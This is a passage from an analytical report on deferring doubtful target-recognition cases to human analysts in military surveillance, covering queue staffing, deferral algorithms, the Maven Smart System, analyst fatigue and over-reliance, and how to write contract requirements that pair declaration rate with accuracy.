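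Analysts can also work faster. If they spend 80 seconds on each case instead of two minutes, five of them can handle 180 cases an hour at 80 percent utilization. Waiting times then look acceptable, but they do not reflect any loss of accuracy, including loss from fatigue.

### Fixed threshold, changing workload

The number of deferred cases is the number of detections multiplied by the share that score below the threshold, and either factor can change while the threshold stays the same. If clear weather raises detections from 1,200 to 1,800 an hour and the declaration rate stays at 90 percent, analysts receive 180 deferred cases an hour instead of 120.

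The share of cases deferred changes with the scene. Suppose the recognizer abstains on 30 percent of vehicles in woodland and 5 percent of those in open country. When a fifth of the vehicles are in woodland, it abstains on 10 percent overall. If the aircraft moves to an area where half are in woodland, it abstains on 17.5 percent, or 210 cases an hour. The threshold is the same, but the five analysts now receive 40 percent more cases than they can handle.

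A unit can hold the workload constant by sending analysts the 120 most doubtful cases each hour, whatever their scores. The effective threshold and the selective risk then change with the traffic. In the woodland example, the recognizer would have to declare 90 cases an hour that it would have withheld under its old threshold.

### Algorithms that respect capacity

In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) added workload limits for each analyst to learning to defer. Their method estimates how likely each analyst is to be right on each case. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once, keeping each analyst within their limit. Managers can change the limits from day to day without retraining the models.

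Assigning cases together, rather than one at a time, matters when the best analyst has limited capacity. Suppose two analysts can each take one more image. Analyst 1 has a 95 percent chance of labeling image X correctly and a 90 percent chance of labeling image Y correctly. Analyst 2's chances are 90 percent on X and 60 percent on Y. Giving X to its best analyst leaves Y to analyst 2, for an expected 1.55 correct labels. Giving Y to analyst 1 and X to analyst 2 raises the expected number to 1.80.

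Alves and colleagues tested the method on applications to open bank accounts, with a team of nine simulated fraud analysts and a classifier. Each of the ten received about a tenth of the alerts. The method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4 percent on average. In one of the six settings, the cost per 100 cases was 3.19, compared with 3.55 for an earlier deferral method that filled the best analyst's quota first, 3.5 for random assignment and 4.01 for the classifier alone. In another, the method did no better than random assignment. Alves and colleagues trained the classifier separately from the deferral rule because a jointly trained classifier would do badly when staff are absent, as it would on a drone cut off from its analysts.

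Wu and colleagues account for limited capacity by subtracting a penalty from each agent's expected accuracy, larger for agents in high demand, and giving the case to the agent with the highest result. The right penalties aren't known in advance, so the rule sets them using a counter for each agent. If an analyst's share of cases is 10 percent, each assigned case raises the analyst's counter by 0.9, and every other case lowers it by 0.1, though never below zero. The penalty is half the counter, so one deferral adds 45 percentage points to the analyst's penalty for the next case, and this increase fades over nine cases.

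In tests on medical images with two classifiers trained at different hospitals, and on noisy photographs with a human labeler and a neural network, the rule beat random assignment at every split of the workload. On the medical images, with an equal split, its error rate was about 23 percent, against 16 percent for an optimistic benchmark that learned from all the test data and had no workload limits. Random assignment is a weak baseline, though, and a plain confidence threshold that deferred the same number of cases would have been a harder one to beat. Collecting tasks into batches lowered the error rate modestly but added delay, and very large batches did worse because the rule learned too slowly.

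Wu's rule sets capacity as a share of the cases, so an analyst's workload grows with traffic. An analyst with a 10 percent share gets 120 cases when there are 1,200 detections and 180 when there are 1,800. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead sets lower and upper limits on a person's cumulative workload.

### A threshold that follows the backlog

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, added congestion to the problem of reviewing posts on social platforms, where a backlog delays the human decisions from which the algorithm learns. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, worked out the best policy for a queue of this kind. In their model, one question at a time reaches a language model, which gives an answer and a confidence level. The system either releases the answer or sends the question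 to experts. The number of questions waiting, B, changes by

B(next) = max(0, B + A − C)

where A is 1 if the system defers and C is the number of questions the experts finish in that round. The system pays for each wrong answer it releases, for each deferral, and for each question waiting in each round.

The best policy is to defer a case when the model's accuracy at that case's confidence level is below 1 − M(B), where M(B) is the loss from adding one more case to a queue of length B, and a wrong answer has a loss of 1. This is Chow's rule with M(B) in place of the fixed loss c for deferring. Because M(B) includes the extra waiting, the threshold falls as the backlog grows, and no fixed threshold is optimal.

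Their experiments set a penalty of 0.25 for each deferral and 0.03 for each round of waiting. The experts had a 35 percent chance of finishing a question in each round, and the queue held at most eight. If no more questions were coming, the formulas would defer a question when the model's chance of answering it correctly was below a threshold of 0.69 with no questions waiting, 0.44 with three waiting and 0.09 with seven. An answer with a 50 percent chance of being right would therefore go to an expert if the queue was empty, but not if three questions were waiting. When more questions are coming, the threshold is the same or lower, because later questions may have to wait behind the new one.

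The system must also learn how accurate the model is at each confidence level, and it learns only from questions that experts have finished. A run of lucky early results can lead it to release every answer at some level, after which it receives no evidence that would correct the error. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy, which leads to more deferrals while evidence is scarce.

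They tested the method over 100,000 questions from school mathematics, harder mathematics and medical exams, using two small language models. They measured regret, the extra loss compared with a policy that knew the true accuracies from the start. A more aggressive version of their method had the lowest regret in all six tests. On the medical questions, where confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, a rule that treated the model's confidence as its accuracy had 20 to 65 times as much regret. Rules that ignored the queue generally did much worse when experts were slow to answer, but were competitive when experts answered at once.

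The model assumes that experts are always right and that delay is equally harmful for every question. But in a target queue, a possible missile launcher loses value much faster than a parked truck. The model also gives every question the same expected review time, but Saketos and colleagues suggest that low-confidence questions may take longer. If so, a unit that measures review time on ordinary images will underestimate the staff it needs for deferred ones.

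### Staffing drone video

The best public staffing figures come from the 2000s and 2010s, when analysts watched drone video without much automatic help. In *The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation* (2012), Menthe, Cordova and colleagues at RAND put the full crew for one Predator or Reaper patrol, which uses several aircraft and shifts to provide continuous coverage, at up to 192 people. Of these, 84 processed and interpreted the data, including 30 video analysts and 23 analysts of intercepted signals. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes about five people, so 30 video analysts keep six on duty for a single narrow camera view.

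The Air Force had about 4,750 people analyzing video from its remotely piloted aircraft when RAND projected the future workload. RAND expected the number of camera views to rise from under 60 to nearly 4,000 by 2015, because new wide-area sensors would each supply ten or more. At 30 analysts per view, that would take 120,000 people. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Let the Machine do It*, Lieutenant General Larry James, the Air Force intelligence chief, cited a RAND estimate of more than 100,000 analysts by 2016 and said, "Obviously, we can't do that".

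RAND's proposals included a "triage" mechanism to direct analysts to the areas that needed them most, much like ranking by stakes. Cordova, Millard and colleagues (2013), in *Motion Imagery Processing and Exploitation (MIPE)*, recommended software that points analysts to the significant frames. Continuous watching takes the same number of people whether or not anything happens, but when a recognizer passes on only doubtful cases, staffing depends on traffic and can be calculated with the queue formula.

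### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven. The government owns it and Palantir develops it (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). It combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps. Its algorithms highlight images for analysts to review, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The software then carries a proposed target through the chain of approval to a firing unit and stores the damage assessment afterward. Pentagon official James Mazol said the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

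Several people have given figures for its speed, and they count different things.

| Figure | Who gives it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets a day, then 5,000 | Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter | Targets the system could process before and after the addition of large language models |
| Over 2,000 in 96 hours | Defense Department officials | Targets in Iran that US forces identified with Maven and bombed |
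| 13,000 in 38 days | Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer | Targets struck in the same campaign with Maven's help |
| 1,000 an hour | Army leaders, through Probasco | Decisions to choose or dismiss a target, as a goal |

GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports Manson's figures. Strikes averaged about 500 a day over the first four days and 340 a day over the whole period, well below the claimed capacity of 5,000.

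Probasco also reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell with roughly 20 people, while the earlier cell had the support of more than 2,000. Her brief draws on unattributed interviews with members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, many of whom had reason to present the project favorably. The corps also developed the system in exercises, where crews fire at practice targets, while the 2003 cell worked in a war.

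To meet the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, 20 people working without pause would have 72 seconds per decision, if one person handles each decision. If each decision took two minutes, the work would need about 33 people working without pause, or about 42 at 80 percent utilization.

The effect of the rise from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day depends on how many of them a person reviews. If an analyst spends two minutes on every target, the unit needs two analysts on duty at 1,000 a day (69 percent utilization) and nine at 5,000 (77 percent) to keep utilization below 80 percent. If the software settled 90 percent of targets alone, one analyst could review the rest even at 5,000 a day. To keep the number of deferred cases constant through the fivefold increase, the abstention rate would have to fall from 10 to 2 percent. The published figures include neither an abstention rate nor the time an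 analyst spends on each case.

Manson describes an Army targeter who ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little insight into why the software had flagged each target. At that pace he could clear a very long queue. Terrill cites officials who say Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day. At two minutes a page, reading one day's pages would take 25,000 eight-hour shifts, and even a 1 percent sample would take 250 people a day.

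## Vigilance, alert fatigue and over-reliance among analysts

The queue calculations and most of the deferral rules above use a fixed accuracy for each analyst, such as 90 percent. A real analyst's accuracy depends on how long they have been on watch, how rare the targets are, and how many earlier alerts were worthless. A recognizer that abstains affects all three, because its threshold determines which images the analyst sees and how many.

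### The fall in detection during a watch

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators on patrol aircraft seemed to miss submarines late in a watch. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer that moved one step a second around a blank dial. Twelve times each half hour it jumped two steps, and they had to press a key. In results published in 1948, they missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour and 26 to 28 percent in each later one. This decline is called the vigilance decrement. It disappeared when volunteers alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, and also when Mackworth told them after each signal whether they had caught it. Image analysts rarely get such feedback, because nobody confirms what most vehicles in enemy territory were.

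Psychologists still disagree about why performance declines during a long watch. A tired watcher may distinguish targets less well, demand more evidence before responding, or stop paying attention for a few seconds at a time. McCarley and Yamani (2021) found signs of all three in a single task. The cause matters to a commander because an instruction can correct excessive caution but not poor discrimination, which requires rest.

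The effect is also hard to find in some real jobs. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) ran a trial of breast screening in England with nearly 1.2 million women, in which two radiologists read each woman's scans. In half of the batches, the second radiologist read the scans in reverse order, so that the two would tire at different points. This made no difference to detection. The radiologists found cancer in 0.88 percent of women with the reversed order and 0.87 percent without it. But the batches averaged only about 32 women, so the trial provides little evidence about an eight-hour shift.

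The system puts each deferred case on the analyst's screen for a decision, so the analyst doesn't have to notice it first. Mackworth's results therefore apply most directly to someone watching raw video for targets that the prescreener missed. An analyst who works through deferred cases all day instead has to make a long run of difficult judgments.

### Drone crews and image analysts

Tvaryanas and MacPherson (2009) surveyed Predator drone crews before and after the Air Force changed their shift schedule. Fatigue did not fall significantly, which they attributed mainly to understaffing that left crews too little time to recover. A unit that runs a post around the clock with fewer than the five people it needs is likely to see the same result under any shift schedule.

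Too little work also causes problems. Cummings and colleagues (2013) had volunteers supervise several simulated drones for four hours with very little to do. The best performer paid the most attention, but some of the next best were distracted about 30 percent of the time. In the queue formula, lower utilization means shorter waits, but the formula doesn't account for analysts being distracted when a case arrives.

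Evidence on image analysts is weaker. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* describes labeling imagery as tedious work that can lead to burnout and errors from fatigue, but cites no study. It presents automation as the remedy. A week into the first combat trials, in late 2017, Maven's algorithm was right about 80 percent of the time, so anyone checking its output would still have had to catch errors in about one label in five.

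### Rare targets

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to find tools among other objects in cluttered images that resembled airport baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when one image in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. This low-prevalence effect appears even when searchers are not tired.

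Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suggested that the volunteers were pressing "no" too quickly out of habit. When they let people correct their last answer, the effect vanished in their task. Wolfe's group offered the same correction in its baggage task, but the effect remained. Their volunteers had mostly become more reluctant to answer "yes", and short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback reduced the misses.

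Radiologists also miss a larger share of cancers when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added a set of mammograms to the normal workload of a screening clinic, where few mammograms show cancer, and had radiologists read the same set in a session where half did. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent in the session.

Expectations affect soldiers in a similar way. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a summary of a Canadian defense research project, describes an experiment in which 28 reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided which figures to engage. Before some blocks of encounters, they read a general threat warning, which made them report more figures as hostile. They did not detect significantly more of the real enemies, and they mistook friends and neutrals for enemies slightly more often. The warning seems to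 have made them require less evidence without improving their ability to tell the groups apart.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly or carelessly after many alerts of little value. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave volunteers a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were genuine. About nine in ten volunteers responded to roughly the same percentage of alarms as were genuine. When a quarter of alarms are genuine, someone who answers a quarter of them at random will, on average, respond to only a quarter of the emergencies.

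Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied how 112 primary care clinicians responded to reminders in an electronic records system. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30 percent with each additional reminder in the same visit. At that rate, three extra reminders would cut acceptance to about a third of its original level.

False alarms do not always have this result. Wickens and colleagues (2009) studied 495 warnings of possible collisions at five American air traffic control centers, and 45 percent of them were false. Controllers at centers with more false warnings ignored more warnings, but there was no evidence that they ignored the true ones or reacted more slowly. They could often see the conflict developing on their own screens and had acted before the warning came. The volunteers in the 1995 experiment could not check for themselves in this way, and neither can an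 analyst who receives a single cropped image with no map or video around it. Showing analysts the surroundings may therefore do more to prevent alert fatigue than cutting the number of deferrals.

Analysts are partly right to discount alerts after seeing many worthless ones. If 95 of the last 100 deferred cases were trucks, "truck" is a good first guess for the next one. Similarly, when most aircraft in an area are friendly, it takes more evidence to conclude that one is hostile. Expecting trucks becomes harmful when the enemy moves launchers into the area and the analyst doesn't adjust.

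### A caseload made of hard images

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, used a model to detect whether animals were present in photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. The model deferred 1,297 of about 150,000 test images. It was right on 97.8 percent of the images it kept and would have been right on only 57.7 percent of those it deferred.

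People also found the deferred images hard. Individual volunteers had labeled 96.1 percent of the images correctly in the data used to design the rule. In the experiment, people who saw a sample of deferred images with no message about the model were right 58.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the drop, because the participants were online recruits with brief training and the model had gotten half of the sampled images wrong. Adjusting the sample to match the model's real accuracy on deferred images still gives only about 60 percent, barely better than the model alone.

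A deferral rule that uses an analyst's average accuracy will defer too many cases if analysts are less accurate on the deferred ones. Suppose analysts label 95 percent of all images correctly but only 70 percent of the deferred ones, and the time spent on each deferral is counted as 0.05 of an error. A designer using the average would set the deferral penalty c at 0.10 and Chow's threshold at 0.90, but the right values are 0.35 and 0.65. The system would send analysts many cases that it could have labeled better itself. Deferred cases may also take longer. Bondi and colleagues allowed five to ten seconds for a difficult photograph and one second for an easy one.

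Abstention also changes the mix of targets and clutter. About 30 percent of the Serengeti photographs contain an animal, compared with 46 percent of the deferred ones. The same can happen with military targets. Suppose 10 of 1,000 detected vehicles are launchers, and the system defers 100 vehicles to analysts. If the system has trouble recognizing launchers and defers 8 of them, launchers make up 8 of the analysts' 100 cases, and Wolfe's results suggest a miss rate nearer 16 percent than 30. If it recognizes launchers easily and defers only one, launchers make up one case in 100. The second system is better at recognizing launchers, but its analysts are more likely to miss the one they receive.

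Analysts who see only difficult images also lose practice on ordinary ones. The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced software to highlight growths. In examinations without the software, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterward. The study was not randomized, so changes in patients or workload might explain part of the drop. The random sample of declared images that a unit needs for its deferral records could double as practice, particularly if it includes vehicles whose identity is known.

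### Telling the analyst that the system deferred

Bondi and colleagues also tested what the screen should show with a deferred image. Each of the 198 participants judged 80 deferred photographs, 20 under each of four conditions. The figures in the last two rows are calculated from the published averages.

| Message shown with the image | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
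| The model's prediction | about 56% |
| Both | about 59% |

Participants did 3.5 percentage points better when they knew about the deferral. Bondi and colleagues think participants inferred that the image was difficult and concentrated harder, but they did not record response times, which might have tested this. Participants saw the message on only half of their images. In a queue made up entirely of deferrals, it would appear on every image, and its effect could well fade.

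Showing people the model's prediction did harm because they followed it when it was wrong. Seeing the prediction alone lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points on images the model got wrong, and raised it by only 5.1 points on images the model got right, since most people already agreed with the model on those. People were also more than twice as likely to be swayed when they were unsure of their own answer.

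Based on these two figures, showing the model's prediction helps on average if the model is right on more than about 63 percent of the deferred cases, and hurts below that. In the recognizer example with 1,000 objects, the system would have labeled 120 of its 200 withheld objects correctly, or 60 percent, so showing the label would make little difference. A military unit would need its own figures, because two wildlife experts who took the same test also did better with the deferral message but reacted somewhat differently to the combinations.

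This conflicts with ambiguity rejection, where a short list such as "T-72 or T-62" saves the analyst time. One solution is to ask for the analyst's own label before revealing the list, as for the deferral records.

### Combat identification aids

Soldiers have had to interpret a machine's failure to respond for longer than image analysts have. With the identification aid that Wang, Jamieson and Hollands studied, a soldier points a rifle-mounted laser at a person, and a friend's helmet transponder replies. No reply can mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder, so the aid in effect abstains on everyone it cannot confirm as a friend.

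The less reliable friendly transponders are, the less a figure's failure to respond suggests that it is an enemy. Suppose half of the figures are enemies and there are no civilians. If 90 percent of friendly transponders work, the odds that a figure that doesn't respond is an enemy are 10 to 1. If only 60 percent work, the odds are 2.5 to 1. If wrongly shooting a friend is counted as nine times as bad as wrongly holding fire, the soldier should shoot when the likelihood ratio of what he sees (enemy to friend) is above 0.9 in the first case and above 3.6 in the second. A soldier who applies the 0.9 threshold when only 60 percent of transponders work relies on the aid too much.

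Wang and colleagues measured reliance by computing the best standard for each level of reliability and comparing it with the standard implied by how often each participant shot enemies and friends. According to Bryant, participants had difficulty estimating how reliable the aid was, and their trust did not match its true accuracy. Those who trusted it more relied on it more, whether or not the trust was justified. When the experimenters told participants the true reliability, both trust and reliance became appropriate.

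Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson compared ways of displaying the reliability of an identification aid. Participants distinguished friend from foe better when a graphic faded as reliability fell. They relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined the identification and its reliability instead of showing them separately. This suggests showing a recognizer's probability as part of the label.

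These experiments took place on computers. In one of them, making the simulated aid more like a real prototype changed how much people trusted it but generally not how much they relied on it. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* examined an infantryman's decision to fire in poor visibility, with an aid that was right either 100 or 60 percent of the time, but it used only twelve soldiers.

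### Accepting declared labels

Deferral also makes the cases a system keeps look settled, because the doubtful ones go to a person. According to GZERO Media, a targeter described by Katrina Manson started out as a skeptic but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept". Manson argues that the military's ability to check its targets is quietly eroding as the process speeds up. The US military maintains that commanders always make the final call. The story concerns one soldier and comes from a summary of an interview, which gives no figures on how many of the targets were wrong.

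A reviewer who accepts nearly every label may still be checking them carefully. If a system declares 1,000 labels with a selective risk of 5 percent, 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer who always clicks "accept" has an acceptance rate of 100 percent. A careful reviewer who catches 25 of the errors and wrongly overturns 10 correct labels has a rate of 96.5 percent. A commander who looks only at the acceptance rate would have trouble telling them apart. The unit could distinguish them by adding 20 labels a day that it knows to be wrong, since the careful reviewer should catch about ten and the other none.

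If Wolfe's results carry over to this kind of checking, reviewers would miss a larger share of a better recognizer's errors. In 1,000 labels, a reviewer would miss about 16 errors out of 100, but 3 out of 10. Fewer errors would get through in total, which is a strong argument for the better recognizer, but the share caught in review would fall from 84 to 70 percent. A program that promises that a human will catch the machine's mistakes should measure the share caught at the error rate it expects in service.

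Older experiments found that people with an aid can do worse than people without one when the aid fails. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those who had only the gauges. Analysts who use a prescreener could likewise overlook more of the targets it misses than analysts who search without one.

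### Fatigue-aware deferral

If an analyst's accuracy falls during a shift, the deferral rule can take that into account. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, from April 2026, models accuracy as a function of ρ, the number of cases the person has already handled in the session:

w(ρ) = w₀ + (w_peak − w₀) · (ρ / ρ_peak)² for ρ up to ρ_peak

w(ρ) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp(k(ρ − ρ_mid))) after that

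Accuracy starts at w₀, rises to w_peak as the person warms up, and then falls toward w_base. The fall is halfway complete at ρ_mid, and k sets its steepness. On one illustrative curve, for a session of 200 images, accuracy starts at 90 percent, reaches 100 percent at the tenth image, and then falls to about 98 percent at the 50th, 85 percent at the 75th and 72 percent at the 100th.

A deferral rule that uses this curve should account for future cases, because each case it sends now makes the person less accurate later. Suppose the classifier is 80 percent likely to be right about an image. Early in the session the person would do better, but it may be best to save their effort for an image on which the classifier is no better than chance. After 100 cases the person would no longer do better, so the system should label the image itself.

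The system learns this by trial and error in simulated sessions of 100 or 200 images. For each image, it receives the image and the person's running total, chooses who decides, and is rewarded with a point if the label is correct. Each session uses a new curve drawn at random from a range, so the system doesn't have to fit a particular person's curve. Two penalties keep the person's share of the cases within limits. The first penalizes deferring and grows while the share is above the upper limit, and the second pushes the share back up if it falls below the lower limit. Limits of 55 and 65 percent, for example, leave the system to label about 40 percent of the images. The limits apply to the average over training sessions, so a single analyst could still exceed them on a given day unless the unit adds a hard cap.

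The next table shows results on the CIFAR-100 photographs. The score is accuracy averaged over all declaration rates. The system was not trained specifically for any of the three patterns.

| Simulated person | Fatigue-aware rule | Best of four other deferral methods |
|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% accuracy | 79.7 | 77.3 |
| Normal fatigue | 76.2 | 71.6 |
| Falls from above 90% to below 50% within 80 images | 71.7 | 67.5 |

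With the broader range of curves, the rule beat the best alternative by 0.9 to 3.0 points on four image sets, including microscope slides of colon tissue and mouse bone. When the person stayed accurate throughout, combining the person and the classifier was no better than using one of them alone. The running total was also not enough to produce the advantage. An ordinary deferral method given a memory and an estimate of the workload improved when it deferred few cases but got worse when it deferred many.

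All of the people in these tests were simulated. In the test closest to real behavior, the simulated person followed a published curve for radiologists reading mammograms, whose detection rate fell from 78 to 66 percent over 100 readings. The rule again outperformed the other methods, but the images were colon slides rather than mammograms.

Some of the assumptions fit a watch floor poorly. The simulated person is equally likely to be right on every image at a given point in the session, while Bondi's participants did far worse on some deferred images than on others. Every case adds the same amount of fatigue, which resets only at the next session, although rest removed the decline in Mackworth's experiment. Because ρ depends on the number of cases and not on time, an analyst who has waited three hours for a case counts as completely fresh. The rule would therefore rely most on the analyst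 on a quiet night, when Mackworth's results suggest caution.

Before a unit uses such a rule, it needs curves from its own analysts. To get them, it must record each label with the time, the number of cases since the last break and the object's true identity, which is practical mainly on a test range. To detect a fall from 78 to 66 percent with reasonable confidence, testers would need about 215 real targets early in the shift and 215 late in it. If one image in ten contains a target, that is more than 2,000 images at each stage. The analysts would have to see these images at the pace and in the mix that the deferral rule would send.

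## Writing a requirement that pairs declaration rate with accuracy

A recognizer can meet a contract that sets a minimum only for accuracy, or only for declaration rate, and still be of little use. Suppose a buyer requires 99 percent of declared labels to be correct. A recognizer that labels only the 100 easiest of every 1,000 objects and gets one wrong complies, but it leaves 900 objects to analysts, who need 30 hours to review them at two minutes each. If the buyer instead requires a declaration rate of at least 80 percent, a program that ignores the sensor data and labels every object "truck" complies, because its declaration rate is 100 percent.

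Limits on declaration rate and accuracy are not enough when one class is very common. In an area where 900 of 1,000 vehicles are trucks, a program that always answers "truck" declares a class for every vehicle and has a selective risk of 10 percent. It would meet a requirement for at least 80 percent declared and at most 10 percent wrong without ever finding a missile launcher. The limits therefore have to apply to each class as well as overall. The Navy's search-rate requirement for its mine-hunting sonar had a similar gap because it set no limit on false alarms.

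### Maximizing correct labels within limits

Laine's search is a natural starting point for a requirement that pairs declaration rate with accuracy. It finds the settings that maximize the true positive rate, the share of targets that the system labels correctly, within limits on errors and abstentions. That rate also accounts for the time a system needs, because extra looks can raise accuracy but delay the label.

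Turnbaugh describes the thresholds in this method as the edges of a window of scores in which the system abstains. The window is defined by its center and half its width. If scores run from 0 for friendly to 1 for hostile, a system with a center of 0.6 and a half-width of 0.15 declares "friendly" at 0.45 or below and "hostile" at 0.75 or above. Moving the center reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Widening the window reduces both kinds and increases abstentions.

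An invented example shows how the limits interact. Suppose 40 percent of vehicles are hostile, and the scores of friendly and hostile vehicles follow bell curves of equal width whose centers are two standard deviations apart. An officer allows the system to label at most 5 percent of friendly vehicles "hostile" and at most 10 percent of hostile vehicles "friendly". The table gives the best result for one sensor and for two equally good sensors whose scores the system averages.

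| Sensors | Hostile vehicles labeled correctly | Lowest abstention rate within both error limits |
|---|---|---|
| One, or two that always make the same errors | 64% | 22% |
| Two, with a correlation of 0.5 | 75% | 12% |
| Two, independent | 88% | 1% |

If the officer also caps abstentions at 20 percent, no setting of the single sensor meets all three limits. Raising the limit on mislabeled friendly vehicles from 5 to 6 percent makes it possible to meet them. Per 1,000 vehicles, that change labels six more friendly vehicles "hostile" and removes about 19 abstentions. An officer who accepts it in effect judges that mislabeling a friendly vehicle is no worse than about three abstentions.

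Laine first tested the method on artificial data in which he controlled the correlation between sensors. He then applied it to measured radar data at four levels of correlation and compared simple logical rules for combining sensors with a neural network. For each combination, he reported the highest true positive rate and the percentage of threshold settings that met every limit. That percentage indicates robustness, as it did in Albrecht's comparison of classifiers.

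Laine's results suggested that reducing correlation within and between radar channels may improve performance. Performance also depended on how many looks the system had to take, the priors, the cap on abstentions and the error limits. The journal version by Laine and his adviser Kenneth Bauer, *A mathematical framework to optimize ATR systems with non-declarations and sensor fusion*, used two radar channels and ten types of ground target. Each of the two ways of combining the channels was best over a different range of conditions. A requirement that leaves out the priors or the permitted number of looks therefore does not determine which system should win a competition.

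Turnbaugh's version of the problem has five performance limits:

- a maximum for critical errors, in which a hostile vehicle gets a friendly label or the reverse
- a maximum for non-critical errors, such as labeling a Scud launcher as a T-72
- a minimum true positive rate
- a minimum declaration rate
- a minimum share of unlisted vehicles that the system recognizes as unlisted

He adds limits on the number of looks, cost, weight, bandwidth and computing time. The critical error rate depends on whether the denominator includes abstentions. His formula divides critical errors by the number of vehicles in a table that has no column for abstentions. In the earlier example of 1,000 objects, the system made 40 critical errors among 800 declarations, so the rate is 5 percent by his formula and 4 percent if the denominator is all 1,000 objects.

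His formula for non-critical errors adds two rates, one for vehicles correctly identified as hostile and one for those correctly identified as friendly. If 10 percent of each group are assigned the wrong type, the formula gives 20 percent. Critical errors are pooled, which causes a different problem. A cap of 5 percent on 800 declarations allows 40 errors, and all 40 could be friendly vehicles labeled hostile.

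### A model requirement

The example requirement below covers a recognizer on a surveillance aircraft that looks for launchers, tanks and trucks. The aircraft passes 400 vehicles an hour, of which 2 percent are launchers, 8 percent tanks, 85 percent trucks and 5 percent other types. Five analysts handle the deferred cases, spending two minutes on each. The limits are illustrative, and a real program would set its own.

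| Clause | Limit | Number counted | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration rate | At least 70% overall and 50% for each listed type | Listed vehicles that get a type label, right or wrong | All listed vehicles in the searched area, including any the system did not detect |
| Selective risk by label | At most 5% for "launcher" and "tank", 10% for "truck" | Wrong labels of that kind | All labels of that kind, including those on unlisted vehicles |
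| Selective risk by true type | At most 5% for launchers and tanks, 10% for trucks | Vehicles of that type with a wrong label | Vehicles of that type with any label |
| Rejection of unlisted types | At least 80% overall and 60% for each type | Unlisted vehicles on which the system abstains for any reason | All unlisted vehicles that the system detects |
| Analyst workload | At most 135 cases in any hour | Cases the system sends to analysts | Each hour with 400 vehicles |
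| Time to resolve | 95% within 15 minutes | Cases that analysts finish within 15 minutes of the abstention | All deferred cases, including any that analysts drop |

The denominator of the declaration rate includes undetected vehicles because a supplier could otherwise raise the rate by tightening the prescreener until only easy vehicles reach the classifier. A coarse label such as "tracked vehicle" does not count as a type label, but a buyer who finds such labels useful can set a separate minimum for them.

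The two limits on selective risk correspond to two ways of reading the confusion matrix. The warfighter starts from the label, and the engineer starts from the true identity. Kerns (2007), in *Automatic Target Recognition User Interface Tool*, another thesis from the Air Force Institute of Technology, noted that the usual performance curves give only the engineer's reading. He built a spreadsheet tool that calculates the warfighter's reading and shows how it changes with the priors.

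Calculating the risk for a label requires a target mix. Suppose a system correctly labels 70 percent of launchers and mislabels 0.5 percent of other vehicles as launchers. In a test with 500 launchers and 500 other vehicles, it gives 350 correct "launcher" labels and two or three wrong ones, a risk of 0.7 percent. In an area with 20 launchers and 980 other vehicles, it gives 14 correct labels and about five wrong ones, a risk of 26 percent. Testers can use any mix on the range, as long as the contract requires them to recalculate the result for the stated mix.

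For unlisted vehicles, an abstention counts whether the system gives novelty or ambiguity as the reason, because either way no false label appears on the screen. The testers should choose the unlisted types and keep them secret from the supplier. Each type has a separate minimum because an average can hide poor performance on one type.

The clauses also have to be consistent with one another. Of 400 vehicles an hour, 380 are listed, and a declaration rate of 70 percent leaves up to 114 of those without a label. If the system also rejects all 20 unlisted vehicles, analysts receive 134 cases, just under the limit of 135. If the buyer had set the limit at 120, a system could have met every accuracy clause and still failed on workload because it correctly rejected the unlisted vehicles. At 135 cases an hour, the analysts' utilization is 90 percent, and the queue formula predicts that they will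 resolve about 96 percent of cases within 15 minutes.

An analyst may resolve a case by labeling the vehicle or by reporting that it can't be identified from the image. Testers should count those reports separately and check the labels against ground truth. Otherwise a team could meet the time limit by resolving cases without properly examining the images.

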